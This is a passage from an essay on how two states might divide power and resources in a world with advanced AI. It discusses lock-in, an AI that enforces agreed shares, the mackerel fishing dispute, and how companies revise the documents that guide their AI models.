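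Shares could also become fixed without any agreement. Forethought's essay considers a future in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever first held a system could then keep it for as long as they liked, whether they got it by arriving first, at an auction or under a treaty. This is a good argument for early deals, because if the parties don't negotiate a lasting division, the fastest one may impose its own.

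A temporary arrangement may become permanent too. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The same could happen under a staged deal, because an expiry date protects B only if B is still strong enough to insist on new talks when the deal expires.

### Removing the threat of breakdown

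An AI that reliably enforced A and B's shares would remove the main danger of freezing them, which is a fight. But the risk of a fight was also B's reason for offering A a new split. Once the AI guarantees B's half, B can ignore A's complaint, however justified it is.

In the mackerel dispute, such an enforcer would have prevented the overfishing. But it would also have kept Iceland's share near zero even after the fish moved into its waters, because Iceland won a larger claim only by fishing outside the agreement.

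This kind of pressure depends on having power, and those who have it are only sometimes in the right. Iceland had boats and a coastline, but a poor country with neither could have had an equally good claim and no way to press it. Advanced AI may also weaken the pressure that ordinary people can apply, since a government that doesn't need their work loses little if they strike. If ordinary people had to renegotiate their share every few years, they would probably get less each time. An enforced share could be their best protection, and removing everyone's power to break the agreement would mostly restrain those who could otherwise take that share.

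The enforcer does much more harm when the original division was unjust or left somebody out. Past injustices have often ended after the people under them stopped cooperating or a new generation saw things differently. MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that people with advanced AI may be able to live indefinitely and choose the values of the beings they create. A ruler could then design a population that approves of the regime. Beetham counted oaths and votes as signs of consent, but they would show nothing if the ruler had designed the subjects to consent.

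A and B could have the AI enforce both the shares and a way of changing them. It could stop either state from seizing anything by force, but carry out any revision that passes an agreed vote. The states would then be safe from a breakdown, and whether an outdated share ever changed would depend on the voting rule. If both states have to consent, B can still refuse forever. If a wider body decides, such as one representing everyone alive, A and B have to trust it with their shares from the start.

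### Documents that companies can rewrite

The documents that now guide AI models are much easier to change. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles for its Claude models with a new constitution. Anthropic expects to revise it and warns that parts may later look badly wrong. The constitution generally ranks three kinds of principal by trust: Anthropic, then the businesses that build on its models, then users. It doesn't assign them numerical weights.

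OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed advice on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. This is a practical argument against fixing detailed terms early, since the people who write them don't know what later systems will be able to do.

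Each company can make these revisions without its users' consent, so the revisions aren't renegotiations between principals. Users who dislike a change can move to another company's model, which gives them a little of the leverage that Iceland had. A and B would lose that option if they shared the only system of its kind. DiGiovanni lists the model spec of a jointly trained AI among the things that advanced AIs might bargain over. Two states training such a system would also have to bargain over who may edit the spec, because a state that could edit it alone could change the shares.
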